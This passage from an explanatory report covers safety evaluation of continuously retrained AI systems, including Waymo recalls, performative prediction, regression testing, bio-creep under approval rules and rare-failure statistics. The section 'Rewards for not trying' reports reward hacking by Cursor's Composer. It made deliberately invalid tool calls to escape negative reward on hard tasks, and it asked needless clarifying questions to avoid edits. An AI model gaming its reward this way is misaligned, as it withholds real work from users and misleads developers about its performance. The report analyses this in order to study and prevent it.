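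The company has several safeguards. It adapts the foundation model separately for each job, so the three resulting models may make different mistakes. The foundation model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which other software can check, although this won't help if an object is missing from the list. The separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path could stop a dangerous manoeuvre that the Critic missed in testing. It is unclear how independent this layer is, because the foundation model supplies some of the signals for validating paths. Finally, the company applies its safety framework to a finished candidate before putting it on the road.

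Waymo (2026) has since introduced a simulator component built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, so simulated scenes may now include things that Waymo's own foundation model would have left out. This reduces the concern about the simulator, but a Critic with a blind spot could still fail to flag bad driving in those scenes.

### Rewards for not trying

A model can also learn to avoid the penalty for failure without failing less often. Jackson and colleagues describe one such case in Composer, which reads files and runs commands through tool calls. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no negative reward.

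Invented numbers show the incentive. Say a success earns 1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. If the chance of success is $p$, an honest attempt is worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is below zero whenever $p$ is less than one half. On hard tasks, the broken call pays better. Cursor's remedy was to count broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration a broken call would then earn −1, and an honest attempt could never do worse.

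Cursor Tab also receives a reward of 0 when it makes no suggestion, but the company chose that value on purpose, whereas Composer's zero came from a data-cleaning rule. A reviewer who checked only the reward formula would have missed the fault, which lay in the choice of which examples entered training. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the team discovered it.

In the other, subtler exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. A good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, so no single question looked wrong. But asking more questions never lowered the reward, and Jackson and colleagues say that editing would have dropped steeply if nobody had stepped in. The team caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

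Proponents of training on live use concede that it gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that real users also make exploits harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who needs working code will object when the model doesn't provide it. Each attempted exploit therefore alerts developers to a flaw they can fix.

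The argument is sound for failures that users can see. A programmer will notice an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may accept an edit with a security hole, which the reward will count as a success. Jackson and colleagues include the condition "If our reward truly captures what users want", which neither of their cases met. The team discovered even the excessive questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, and with a release as often as every five hours, a loophole can shape several versions before anybody checks the monitoring data.

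### Why a stable result can be a bad one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave such loops a general theory. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. Their rule for repeated retraining is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

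The model in service in round $t$ has parameters $\theta_t$, $D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that the world produces while that model is in use, and the loss $\ell$ measures error. In each round, the developer collects data under the current model, picks the new model that would have made the smallest average error on those data, and deploys it. Each new model is therefore the best one for data collected under its predecessor.

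Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature, which determines how clearly one model fits the data best. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining settles if the data shift little enough in response to each new model to keep this ratio below 1. If the ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round.

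When the world reacts more strongly, retraining may never settle. A navigation app might predict that a road will be clear and send everyone there, causing a jam. The next version learns to predict a jam and sends everyone elsewhere, and the one after that sends them back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of the three assumptions fails. Large neural networks generally don't have the required curvature, so the theorem gives no guarantee for Composer or a driverless car.

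A stable model, meaning one that further retraining would leave unchanged because it fits the data it helps to produce, is also not necessarily a good one. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A stable score might put the risk at 30%. Doctors respond with mild treatment, which brings the patient's risk to 30%. The score is then exactly right, but the patient doesn't get the full treatment that would have cut the risk to 10%.

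Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. Their model has one parameter, $\theta$, the world responds with the value $z = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. With $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, the convergence condition holds and each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75. Starting from $\theta = 1$, the losses are as follows, and lower is better:

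| Round | Current version in use | Candidate, tested on current data | Candidate, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | −0.141 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | −0.079 | −0.089 | −0.044 |

In every round the candidate beats the current version on current data, so it would pass an ordinary comparison test, but its release makes things worse. Although the case is artificial, it shows that this comparison isn't a reliable basis for approval when the release itself changes the data.

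There are more hopeful results. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable models lie close to the best one when the model's influence on the data is small and the loss is well behaved. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can find something real even when the influence is large. Suppose a video's watch time depends partly on its quality $f^*$ and partly on the platform's own prediction $f_t$, because the platform displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them. With a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, each retraining gives

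$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two effects. If $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and there is no penalty, predictions run away. With $\delta = 3$ they settle at half of $f^*$, which is too low but ranks the videos correctly. The ranking is safe only if the platform's influence is equally strong for every video. Medical treatment helps some patients far more than others, so a risk score could settle on the wrong order.

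### Evidence from outside the loop

More data of the same kind won't remove these distortions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of people for whom nobody calculates the score. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors would treat the held-out women according to ordinary best practice, and the developers would train the next score on their outcomes alone. Some of these women would miss aspirin that the score would have prompted, but if the group is too small, the next score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Under the paper's assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so it is only four times as high for eight times as many patients.

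Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that omitting a holdout is often less ethical than including one, because a misleading score harms the whole population. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a tool, withholding it may put patients at risk. The better the tool works, the stronger this objection is and the more distorted the tool's records are. Hospitals could randomize whole wards or sites instead, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, and the model may be outdated by then.

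An easier step, which Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, is to record which patients' care changed because of a prediction. This takes staff time and only partly solves the problem. When Vaid and colleagues dropped those patients from the simulated training data, or marked them for the model, specificity did not fully recover. Ansari and colleagues add that marking treated patients can backfire, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

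To find unrecorded failures, the robot company could have people review a random sample of trips, including those that no sensor flagged. A 10% sample would contain about 10 of the 100 pedestrian incidents before the update and 15 of the 150 after it. It would also contain about 10 falls before the update and 1 after it. The sample would show the change in its true proportions, provided that the reviewers recognize the incidents. The main drawback is that the work is tedious. If the robots make a million trips a month, reviewers will have to watch 100,000 of them to find those 15 incidents, and the sample could easily miss a rarer failure.

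Reports from outsiders cost the company less and don't depend on its sensors or its Critic. Video from Atlanta prompted the first federal investigation of Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the repair had worked, after finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened once every car had the corrected software (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). According to Waymo, its cars have not received a citation since March. The regulator has not concluded that the repair failed, and some of the later incidents may have come to light only because more people were watching. The number of outside reports depends partly on how many people are watching, and the reports usually arrive after the new version is in use.

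## How to test whether a retrained version is safer

After retraining on the forty falls, the robot company will probably test the new version on the same forty kerbs first. Passing that test is weak evidence of safety, because the engineers trained the model on images of those kerbs. To call the new version safer, the company also has to show that the repair works on wet kerbs the model has never seen, and that nothing else has got worse. It can test the repair with new recordings of wet kerbs. Checking for regressions is harder because they can appear anywhere, including in conditions the company may see no reason to test, such as snow when it retrains in July.

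### What an update can break

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of older and newer language models. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. But the newer models also got some questions wrong that the older ones had answered correctly. One old model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, five of the updates each broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the old version had got right, a loss of at least 8% in each case.

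These were general upgrades of fairly small models, so a modest retraining on field failures might break less. Still, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that an update can reverse even the old model's confident predictions, and that such losses are most likely when a model has to learn new categories. A repair may well add a category, for example by teaching the robots to treat wet kerbs as a separate class.

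Sheng and Lu tested whether software could pick out the broken cases automatically. They tried several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift between the two versions, and none was best for every task. On one multiple-choice test, low confidence separated broken answers from intact ones with a score of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, but only among questions they already knew the old model had answered correctly. Without this knowledge, the score dropped to about 0.6. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This brought a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because it also discards correct answers from the new model.

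An approver has to compare the old and retrained versions case by case, but some differences will be due to chance because a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed. The tester runs each question several times and divides the change in the success rate by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. A ratio above 1.96 counts as a reliable change. If a model answers a question correctly in 9 of 10 runs before an update and 7 of 10 after it, the ratio is about 1.2, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A drop from 9 to 3 gives a ratio of about 3.5, which counts as reliable.

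Even with this method, about one unchanged question in twenty will cross the threshold by chance, or hundreds in a large test. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) sensibly treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect, not as proof of a fault, so someone has to be available to inspect the failures.

### A test set wears out

When a retrained version fails, the engineers change it and test it again, often on the same cases because good test data are expensive. This is particularly true in medicine, where a doctor may have to supply the right answer for each case. But the engineers learn something about the test set from every result. After enough attempts, they may have unintentionally fitted the model to the test set, in which case its score will be too high.

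Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that included four FDA researchers, simulated an extreme case in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They started with the best possible model, so that any change would make it worse, and had a simulated developer test 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer adjusted the weight of an irrelevant variable, learned only whether the new version had passed, and kept adjusting in the same direction after each pass. When every test used the same threshold, with no correction for earlier tests, the procedure approved at least one inferior version in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, the model's score for ranking cases appeared to have risen by at least 0.02, but the true score had dropped by 0.025 on average. Few developers would do this on purpose, but one who keeps every change that passes and drops every change that fails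 is doing much the same thing.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues propose telling the developer only "approved" or "not approved", and making each test stricter to allow for the number of attempts. Because the developer can respond to each answer in only one of two ways, 15 attempts involve at most $2^{15}-1 = 32{,}767$ possible versions. Dividing a 10% risk of error equally among them is safe, but it leaves about 0.0003% for each test, so few real improvements could pass.

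In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and a developer whose updates usually helped, this equal-shares rule approved two updates on average. A refined rule approved 5.5 and ended with a ranking score of 0.80 instead of 0.75. Under the refined rule, the error allowance of each approved update passes to later tests. The developer also writes down in advance how future versions will be trained, and the correction is milder for versions that stay close to that plan. This is a statistical reason to agree on a plan before the updates begin, as a PCCP requires.

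The drawback is that the engineers learn only that their candidate failed. A list of the failing cases would help them repair it, but would turn those cases into training material. The robot company could keep two sets of recordings, one for the engineers to study and a sealed one for approval. Someone other than the engineers would have to hold the sealed set and replace it from time to time, as Cursor replaces its own benchmark.

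### How much worse is "no worse"?

Most updates improve some things and worsen others, so the approver needs a rule for trade-offs. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, use a two-part rule. An endpoint is a measure of performance that the test tracks. Let $m_k(f)$ be the score of version $f$ on endpoint $k$, with higher scores better, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the non-inferiority margin for that endpoint. A new version $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for $f$ if

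$$
\begin{aligned}
m_k(f') &\ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every endpoint } k,\\
m_k(f') &> m_k(f) \quad \text{for at least one endpoint } k.
\end{aligned}
$$

No endpoint may get worse by more than the margin, and at least one must improve. The starting assumption is that the new version is unacceptable, and approval requires data that make this assumption implausible.

One example is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. In the maker's evaluation, it had a sensitivity (the share of blocked arteries it caught) of 87% and a specificity of 89%. With a margin of five points, an update to 84% sensitivity and 93% specificity would be acceptable, but an update to 81% and 97% would not be, because sensitivity drops by six points.

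With a margin of zero, nearly every update that leaves an endpoint unchanged would fail, because no test of finite size can rule out a very slight decline. But a margin of five points of sensitivity allows up to 50 more missed cases among every 1,000 people with a blocked artery. Whether a gain in specificity justifies that is a medical judgement, which someone has to make before the test begins.

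The choice of endpoints matters just as much, because an average over all kerbs could hide a loss of accuracy on snow-covered ones. Feng, Emerson and Simon point out that a test can use separate endpoints for subgroups to guarantee each a minimum level of accuracy. The company could set one for snow-covered kerbs if someone thinks of it and has enough footage of them.

### How acceptable updates add up

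Even with sensible endpoints, a company can pass this test again and again while its product gets worse. Suppose the margin is five points and each update loses 2.5 points on one endpoint and gains 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Starting from 80% on both, the scores are:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| Update 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% |
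| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% |
| Update 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% |
| Update 8 | 75.00% | 75.00% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, because one endpoint falls by only half the margin and the other improves. But every two updates lower both endpoints by 1.25 points, a cumulative decline called bio-creep. A direct comparison with the original would have revealed it at update 2, which is worse on both endpoints.

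Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a developer who behaves like this over 200 time points, and repeated the simulation 50 times. These were the average scores at the end:

| Approval rule | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Test against the last approved version | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| Test against the first version | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Test against all approved versions | 0.781 | 0.778 |

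When each update was tested only against the last version, sensitivity fell by 7.3 points over successive updates, more than the margin allowed for any one update. The stricter rule, which compares each candidate with all approved versions, allowed about one update on average and then no more.

The simulated developer was trying to cause bio-creep, so the result shows that it can happen, not that it is common. A maker might cause it without meaning to, by simplifying its model to cut costs or by overfitting to its training data several times in a row. It might also come from less innocent changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that companies have used changes of no benefit to extend patents and to hinder competitors who have to compare themselves with a moving benchmark.

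Testing against the first version fails when that version was weak, although it is simpler and looks just as good in this table. In a second simulation, the candidates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Nearly all of them beat the original, so the rule approved about 42 updates, including many that were worse than the version in use. Both endpoints finished at 0.749, compared with 0.799 under the strict rule. Testing against the last approved version, which had done very badly before, finished at 0.801.

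### A budget for mistaken approvals

The strict rule also reduces the risk of approving a bad update by chance. At the usual 5% level, a test will wrongly approve about one in twenty candidates that are only just unacceptable, and a company that proposes an update every month has many chances to have one approved by luck. Feng, Emerson and Simon count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Their rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points.

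It does this with an error budget. Each candidate uses up some of the budget, $\alpha_t$, which is the risk of wrongly approving it. The company chooses these amounts so that

$$\sum_{t \text{ in window}} \alpha_t \le 0.2,$$

and gets each amount back when the candidate leaves the window. A company that spreads the budget evenly over 15 candidates can allow a risk of only about 0.013 for each, roughly a quarter of the usual level. If it proposes fewer, it can spend more on each one and has a better chance of getting a good update approved, so the budget discourages speculative proposals. The software compares a candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with the next, and stops at the first comparison it fails. In this order the comparisons can all use the same $\alpha_t$ without adding to the risk.

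The limit applies to each window separately, so over 200 time points it would permit two or three bad approvals in total. A single limit for the product's whole life would avoid this, but the company would eventually reach it and could never update again.

### When the strict rule does worse

Caution has a cost when the updates are good. In another simulation, the developer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patient data for 40 time points. The scores below are averages over the whole period, so they reflect how well patients fared along the way:

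| Approval rule | Average specificity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.928 | 0.922 |
| Test against the last approved version | 0.879 | 0.840 |
| Test against all approved versions, with error budget | 0.858 | 0.825 |
| Never update | 0.688 | 0.574 |

Approving everything was best by a wide margin. The strict rule had almost caught up by the end, with both endpoints above 0.95, but before then it missed about 97 more patients in every 1,000 with the disease. The first model had learned from only 20 patients, so it had a lot of room to improve. Delaying updates to a mature product would probably do less harm.

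The strict rule also relies on stable conditions. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested it under conditions where performance rose and fell in cycles, and each candidate was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The rule sometimes approved a candidate while it was doing well, and then conditions changed. Average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating, and at the last time point it was 0.633, compared with 0.773. Never updating was bound to do better because every candidate was worse on average by design. The result is still worrying because the error budget gave no protection when past data were a poor guide to which version would be better next.

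Never updating isn't safe either. In the later study, Feng replayed ten years of online restaurant and business reviews, using a model that predicted each reviewer's star rating. The average error of a model locked in January 2008 rose from 0.85 stars at first to 1.15 at the end. On hospital records from a similar period, approving every update gave the lowest average error of all the rules. Repeated testing came close, but it did badly in a simulation where conditions changed each time a test approved an update. No fixed rule was best in every setting. Feng attributes the safety of the learning scheme mainly to its option to abstain.

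Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that none of their automatic rules can both approve good updates quickly and limit mistakes indefinitely. They suggest that human experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. They didn't simulate this arrangement, but it makes sense because experts can question the rule's assumptions, such as whether the monitoring data still represent the patients. The interval would have to suit the product. Cursor could go through about 3,500 versions in two years at one release every five hours, so a fast pipeline might need a review after a set number of updates instead.

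### Failures too rare to count

All these tests assume that failures are common enough to measure. Suppose the robot company wants to show that its new version falls at fewer than 1 in 10,000 wet kerbs. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters in a row without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the company needs a clean run so long that a robot with failure rate $p$ would manage it only 5% of the time:

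$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Under the rule of three, the company needs about 30,000 encounters without a fall to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000. If one robot falls, the company needs about 47,000 encounters in total to get back to 95% confidence.

Good versions will also often fail this test. A robot that falls at 1 in 20,000 wet kerbs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a fall. Even a robot that falls at a tenth of the permitted rate will fail about a quarter of the time.

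A small staged rollout is good at catching a version that falls at one in ten wet kerbs, but it can miss an increase in rare falls. If ten robots each meet 100 wet kerbs a day for a week, they have 7,000 encounters. If the update tripled the failure rate from 1 to 3 in 10,000, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no falls.

For the worst outcomes, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a driverless car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better. Waymo's 200-odd million driverless miles are spread over many software versions.

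Testing on difficult cases can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose wet kerbs make up 2% of all the kerbs the robots meet, and the robots never fall at dry ones. To show fewer than 1 fall per 10,000 kerbs overall, the company only has to show fewer than 1 per 200 wet kerbs. That takes 600 wet kerbs without a fall, instead of 30,000 kerbs of all kinds. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) discuss this kind of stress test in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* and warn that engineers may be wrong about which cases are difficult. That is a serious risk after retraining, because the robots may now fall in different conditions, such as snow, which tests at wet kerbs would not reveal.

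### What the old version's record is worth

Each new release starts with no record of its own. If the robots meet 10,000 wet kerbs a month and the company releases a new version every month, no version will reach 30,000 before it is replaced. The company will therefore want to count the old version's clean record as well. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a record only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, since small changes seldom ruin a system and the old evidence remains relevant. Deciding how much that evidence should count is difficult.

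Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked on this for systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Their central quantity is $c$, the engineers' confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one. If the engineers know that the old version fails with probability $p_A$ each time it has to act, then before any tests the expected failure probability of the new version could be as high as

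$$1 - c\,(1 - p_A).$$

With $p_A = 0.001$ and $c = 0.9$, the formula gives about 0.1, or one failure in ten. The engineers have a 10% doubt that the new version is as good, and they haven't said how bad it might be, so the formula allows for a version that always fails. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately use whichever prior beliefs give the worst result while still fitting what the engineers have said.

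Successful tests soon improve it. In the next example, the engineers don't know the old version's failure probability exactly, but are 99% confident that it is at most 0.001. The table shows the worst-case expected failure probability of the new version:

| Failure-free tests of the new version | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
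| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

After 1,000 failure-free tests, the failure probability the engineers can claim for the new version is nearly as low as the one they claimed for the old version, but further tests don't lower it any more. The engineers have said only that the old version's failure probability is probably no more than 0.001 and that the new version's is probably no higher, so in the worst case both are exactly 0.001. Littlewood and colleagues agree that this worst-case result is too cautious to be useful. To claim a lower figure, the engineers need grounds for believing that the old version's failure probability may be far below 0.001, for example a real chance that it has no faults. It is conceivable that a simple shutdown program has no faults, but hardly that a neural network that reads camera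 images has none.

Littlewood and colleagues show that engineers who are certain a new version is no worse than the old one are being optimistic, rather than cautious, if they assume the two have the same failure probability. In one of their examples, the old version's failure probability is uncertain but averages about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests of the new version without a failure, this assumption gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million. The worst case consistent with the engineers' belief is about 26 in a million, nearly three times as high. The assumption overlooks the possibility that the new version improved just enough to survive the tests if the old one was bad, but did not improve if the old one was excellent.

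In calculations by Salako and colleagues, a longer failure-free record for the old version reduces the number of tests the new version needs, but only up to a point, after which the number rises without limit. The better the old version is, the easier it is for a new one to be worse, and the beliefs assumed in their examples allow for one that is much worse. A company with an excellent safety record therefore can't assume that the record applies to its next release.

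In practice, much depends on $c$, and the most convincing source for it would be the company's own history. If 4 of its last 40 updates raised the failure rate, the company should not claim more than about 90% confidence in the next one unless something about the process has changed. That count requires measuring the failure rate after every update, including the ones that drew no complaints. Waymo's school-bus repair shows that even a targeted fix can leave doubts a year later.

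The type of change also matters. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. The new system can fail only where both the old system and the monitor fail, so confidence that it is no worse can be very high, apart from a small risk that the monitor itself causes trouble. For the robots, the monitor might be a rule that stops them near any wet kerb. Most of the old record would still apply, although stopping in the middle of a crossing would be a new kind of failure. There is no comparable argument that a retrained model fails only where the old one did.

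## How the operating envelope moves outward

When the robot company let its fleet out in heavy rain, it treated evidence about light rain as evidence about rain in general.

Suppose the robots used to fall at 10 of the 10,000 kerbs they met each month in light rain, and the retrained version falls at 5. In heavy rain, it falls at 5 in every 1,000. If the company also sends the robots over 4,000 kerbs a month in heavy rain, they will fall there 20 times, and total monthly falls will rise from 10 to 25. Engineers who check the repair in light rain will correctly report that falls there have halved. They can also retrain the system on the 20 new falls, and if that works, somebody will propose running the robots in snow.

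The company loosens the operating limits after a repair. When new failures appear in the harder conditions, it makes another repair instead of restoring the old limits.

### Growth that nobody has to approve

Letting the robots out in heavy rain was a formal expansion. Somebody changed a written limit, so there was at least a decision to approve. The company could instead have kept to light rain and sent out more robots, which would have changed no limit. More use can still mean more harm, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use:

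| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 million | 4 million |
| Failures per million miles | 2 | 1 |
| Failures | 2 | 4 |

The total number of failures rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In this example, the company can truthfully report that it has halved its failure rate, even though the city has twice as many failures to deal with.

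A large fleet can also fail in ways that a single car cannot, because cars that run the same software may all stop for the same reason at the same time. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some driverless cars stopped in traffic and contributed to gridlock. According to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*, Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run the city's transport agency, wanted regulators to ask how many autonomous vehicles are reasonable for a given time, place and weather.

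Users can also come to rely on a system for more than anyone approved. A hospital may install an alarm to draw attention to patients in danger, and its nurses may come to treat silence as proof that a patient is safe. Vaid and colleagues allowed for this in their simulation by adding deaths from neglect among patients the model had rated safe. Robotaxi passengers have less scope for this because they can't order the car to drive through snow, but they may sell their own car or stop learning the bus routes. As people depend more on a service, it becomes harder to narrow its limits again. When Waymo suspended service during floods in May 2026, a representative acknowledged that "riders count on us to get around", the Miami Herald reported.

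### The comparison with human drivers

A growing fleet can cause more failures and still prevent more accidents overall. Suppose human drivers would have caused 3 failures per million miles. The first fleet in the table drives a million miles and causes 2 failures, so it prevents 1. The larger fleet causes 4 failures where human drivers would have caused 12, so it prevents 8. Keeping the fleet small to avoid the rise from 2 failures to 4 would therefore lead to more accidents, because human drivers would drive the remaining miles.

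This reply depends on the new miles replacing human ones. If a share $s$ of the 4 million miles replaces human driving and the rest is extra traffic, the fleet does more good than harm only when

$$12s > 4, \quad \text{so} \quad s > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The case for widening the envelope also depends on a comparison under the same conditions. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, reports fewer injury crashes than its human benchmarks, which cover surface streets. That comparison is decent evidence for sending more cars onto such streets, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than people on freeways, and an average over all weather is weak evidence about floods. For delivery robots in heavy rain, the relevant alternative may be a courier on a bicycle or a customer who cooks, rather than a human driver with an average record.

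### What pushes the limits outward

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People notice cost and effort every day, but may discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. Extra layers of protection can make that boundary harder to find, because breaking through one layer has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

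David Woods, an American researcher on safety in complex systems, argues that people exploit an improvement to work faster or harder, so the system ends up near its limits again. He calls this the law of stretched systems. The robot company could use better kerb detection to have fewer falls in light rain, or to make more deliveries in worse weather with as many falls as before.

These accounts are suspiciously easy to apply after an accident. Every company is under cost pressure, and any company that has just had an accident was, in hindsight, close to some boundary. Rasmussen's model has no unit for the distance to the boundary or the speed of the drift, so it cannot be used to predict when the next accident will happen.

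Woods's law is testable because it implies that better safety equipment will lead to more demanding use. Aschenbrenner and Biehl described a 1980s trial with Munich taxis that supports it. Taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and the drivers with antilock brakes braked harder. Seat belts are a counterexample, because they have saved many lives even if some people drive a little faster when wearing one. One plausible reason is that better brakes let a driver do something new, whereas a seat belt only helps in a crash. If so, the company is more likely to use up the safety gain from better kerb detection than the gain from, say, softer bumpers.

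For retrained systems, a fair test would compare how often a company widens its limits after a repair and at other times. A growing company is always entering new cities, so an expansion after a repair proves little by itself. Outsiders would need a dated record of the company's internal limits to run this test. Without one, the best available evidence is a few cases, such as Waymo's two recalls in 2026.

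### Flooded roads

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in late February 2026. In early April, one of its cars got caught in high water there, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. About two weeks later, on 20 April, floodwater swept another of its cars off the road and into a creek, which led to the recall.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo described its interim remedy (the weather controls and map changes) as a change to the "approved scope of operation". In its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA accepted the report but required an amended one with the final remedy.

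On 20 May, nine days after that letter, an unoccupied Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. The Next Web reported that a software patch had failed, but the only remedy in the recall report at that point was the operating restrictions, which were meant to keep the cars off faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. A narrower envelope protects people only if the company can tell when conditions fall outside it, which is hard when a storm moves quickly or a flood starts on another kind of street.

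Waymo then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that service was suspended in six cities by 25 May. Service resumed in some cities within days, but not in San Antonio until September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had changed its weather alerts and updated its software to detect floodwater better and navigate around it. The cars drove in San Antonio without customers for a few weeks before the public could ride again.

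Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that when rain reached San Francisco, a Waymo car stopped on November 18 in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the only passable lanes. Stopping was much safer for anyone in the car than driving on, but it held up the traffic behind. It isn't known whether the flood repair made the car more likely to stop there. If it did, a test that counted only cars entering floodwater would have counted the stop as a success.

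Waymo suspended Bay Area service that day. The following Monday it paused service in San Francisco again, this time before the storm arrived. The mayor announced that the company had agreed to the pause (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Seven months after the San Antonio flood, Waymo was still handling the worst rain partly by suspending service. This doesn't fit a simple pattern in which each repair allows the cars to drive in heavier rain.

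### Freeway construction zones

The freeway case comes closer. Waymo gave freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year before it offered them to the public, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. What happened next, with details from the recall report and news coverage, was this:

| Date | Event | Effect on freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
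| November 2025 | Public rides begin in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix | Expands |
| April 2026 | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in six events | Waymo restricts it |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo pauses it in four markets, now including Miami |
| 16–29 June | The fleet receives corrected software | Begins to resume on 25 June |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides return in Phoenix | Reopens in stages |
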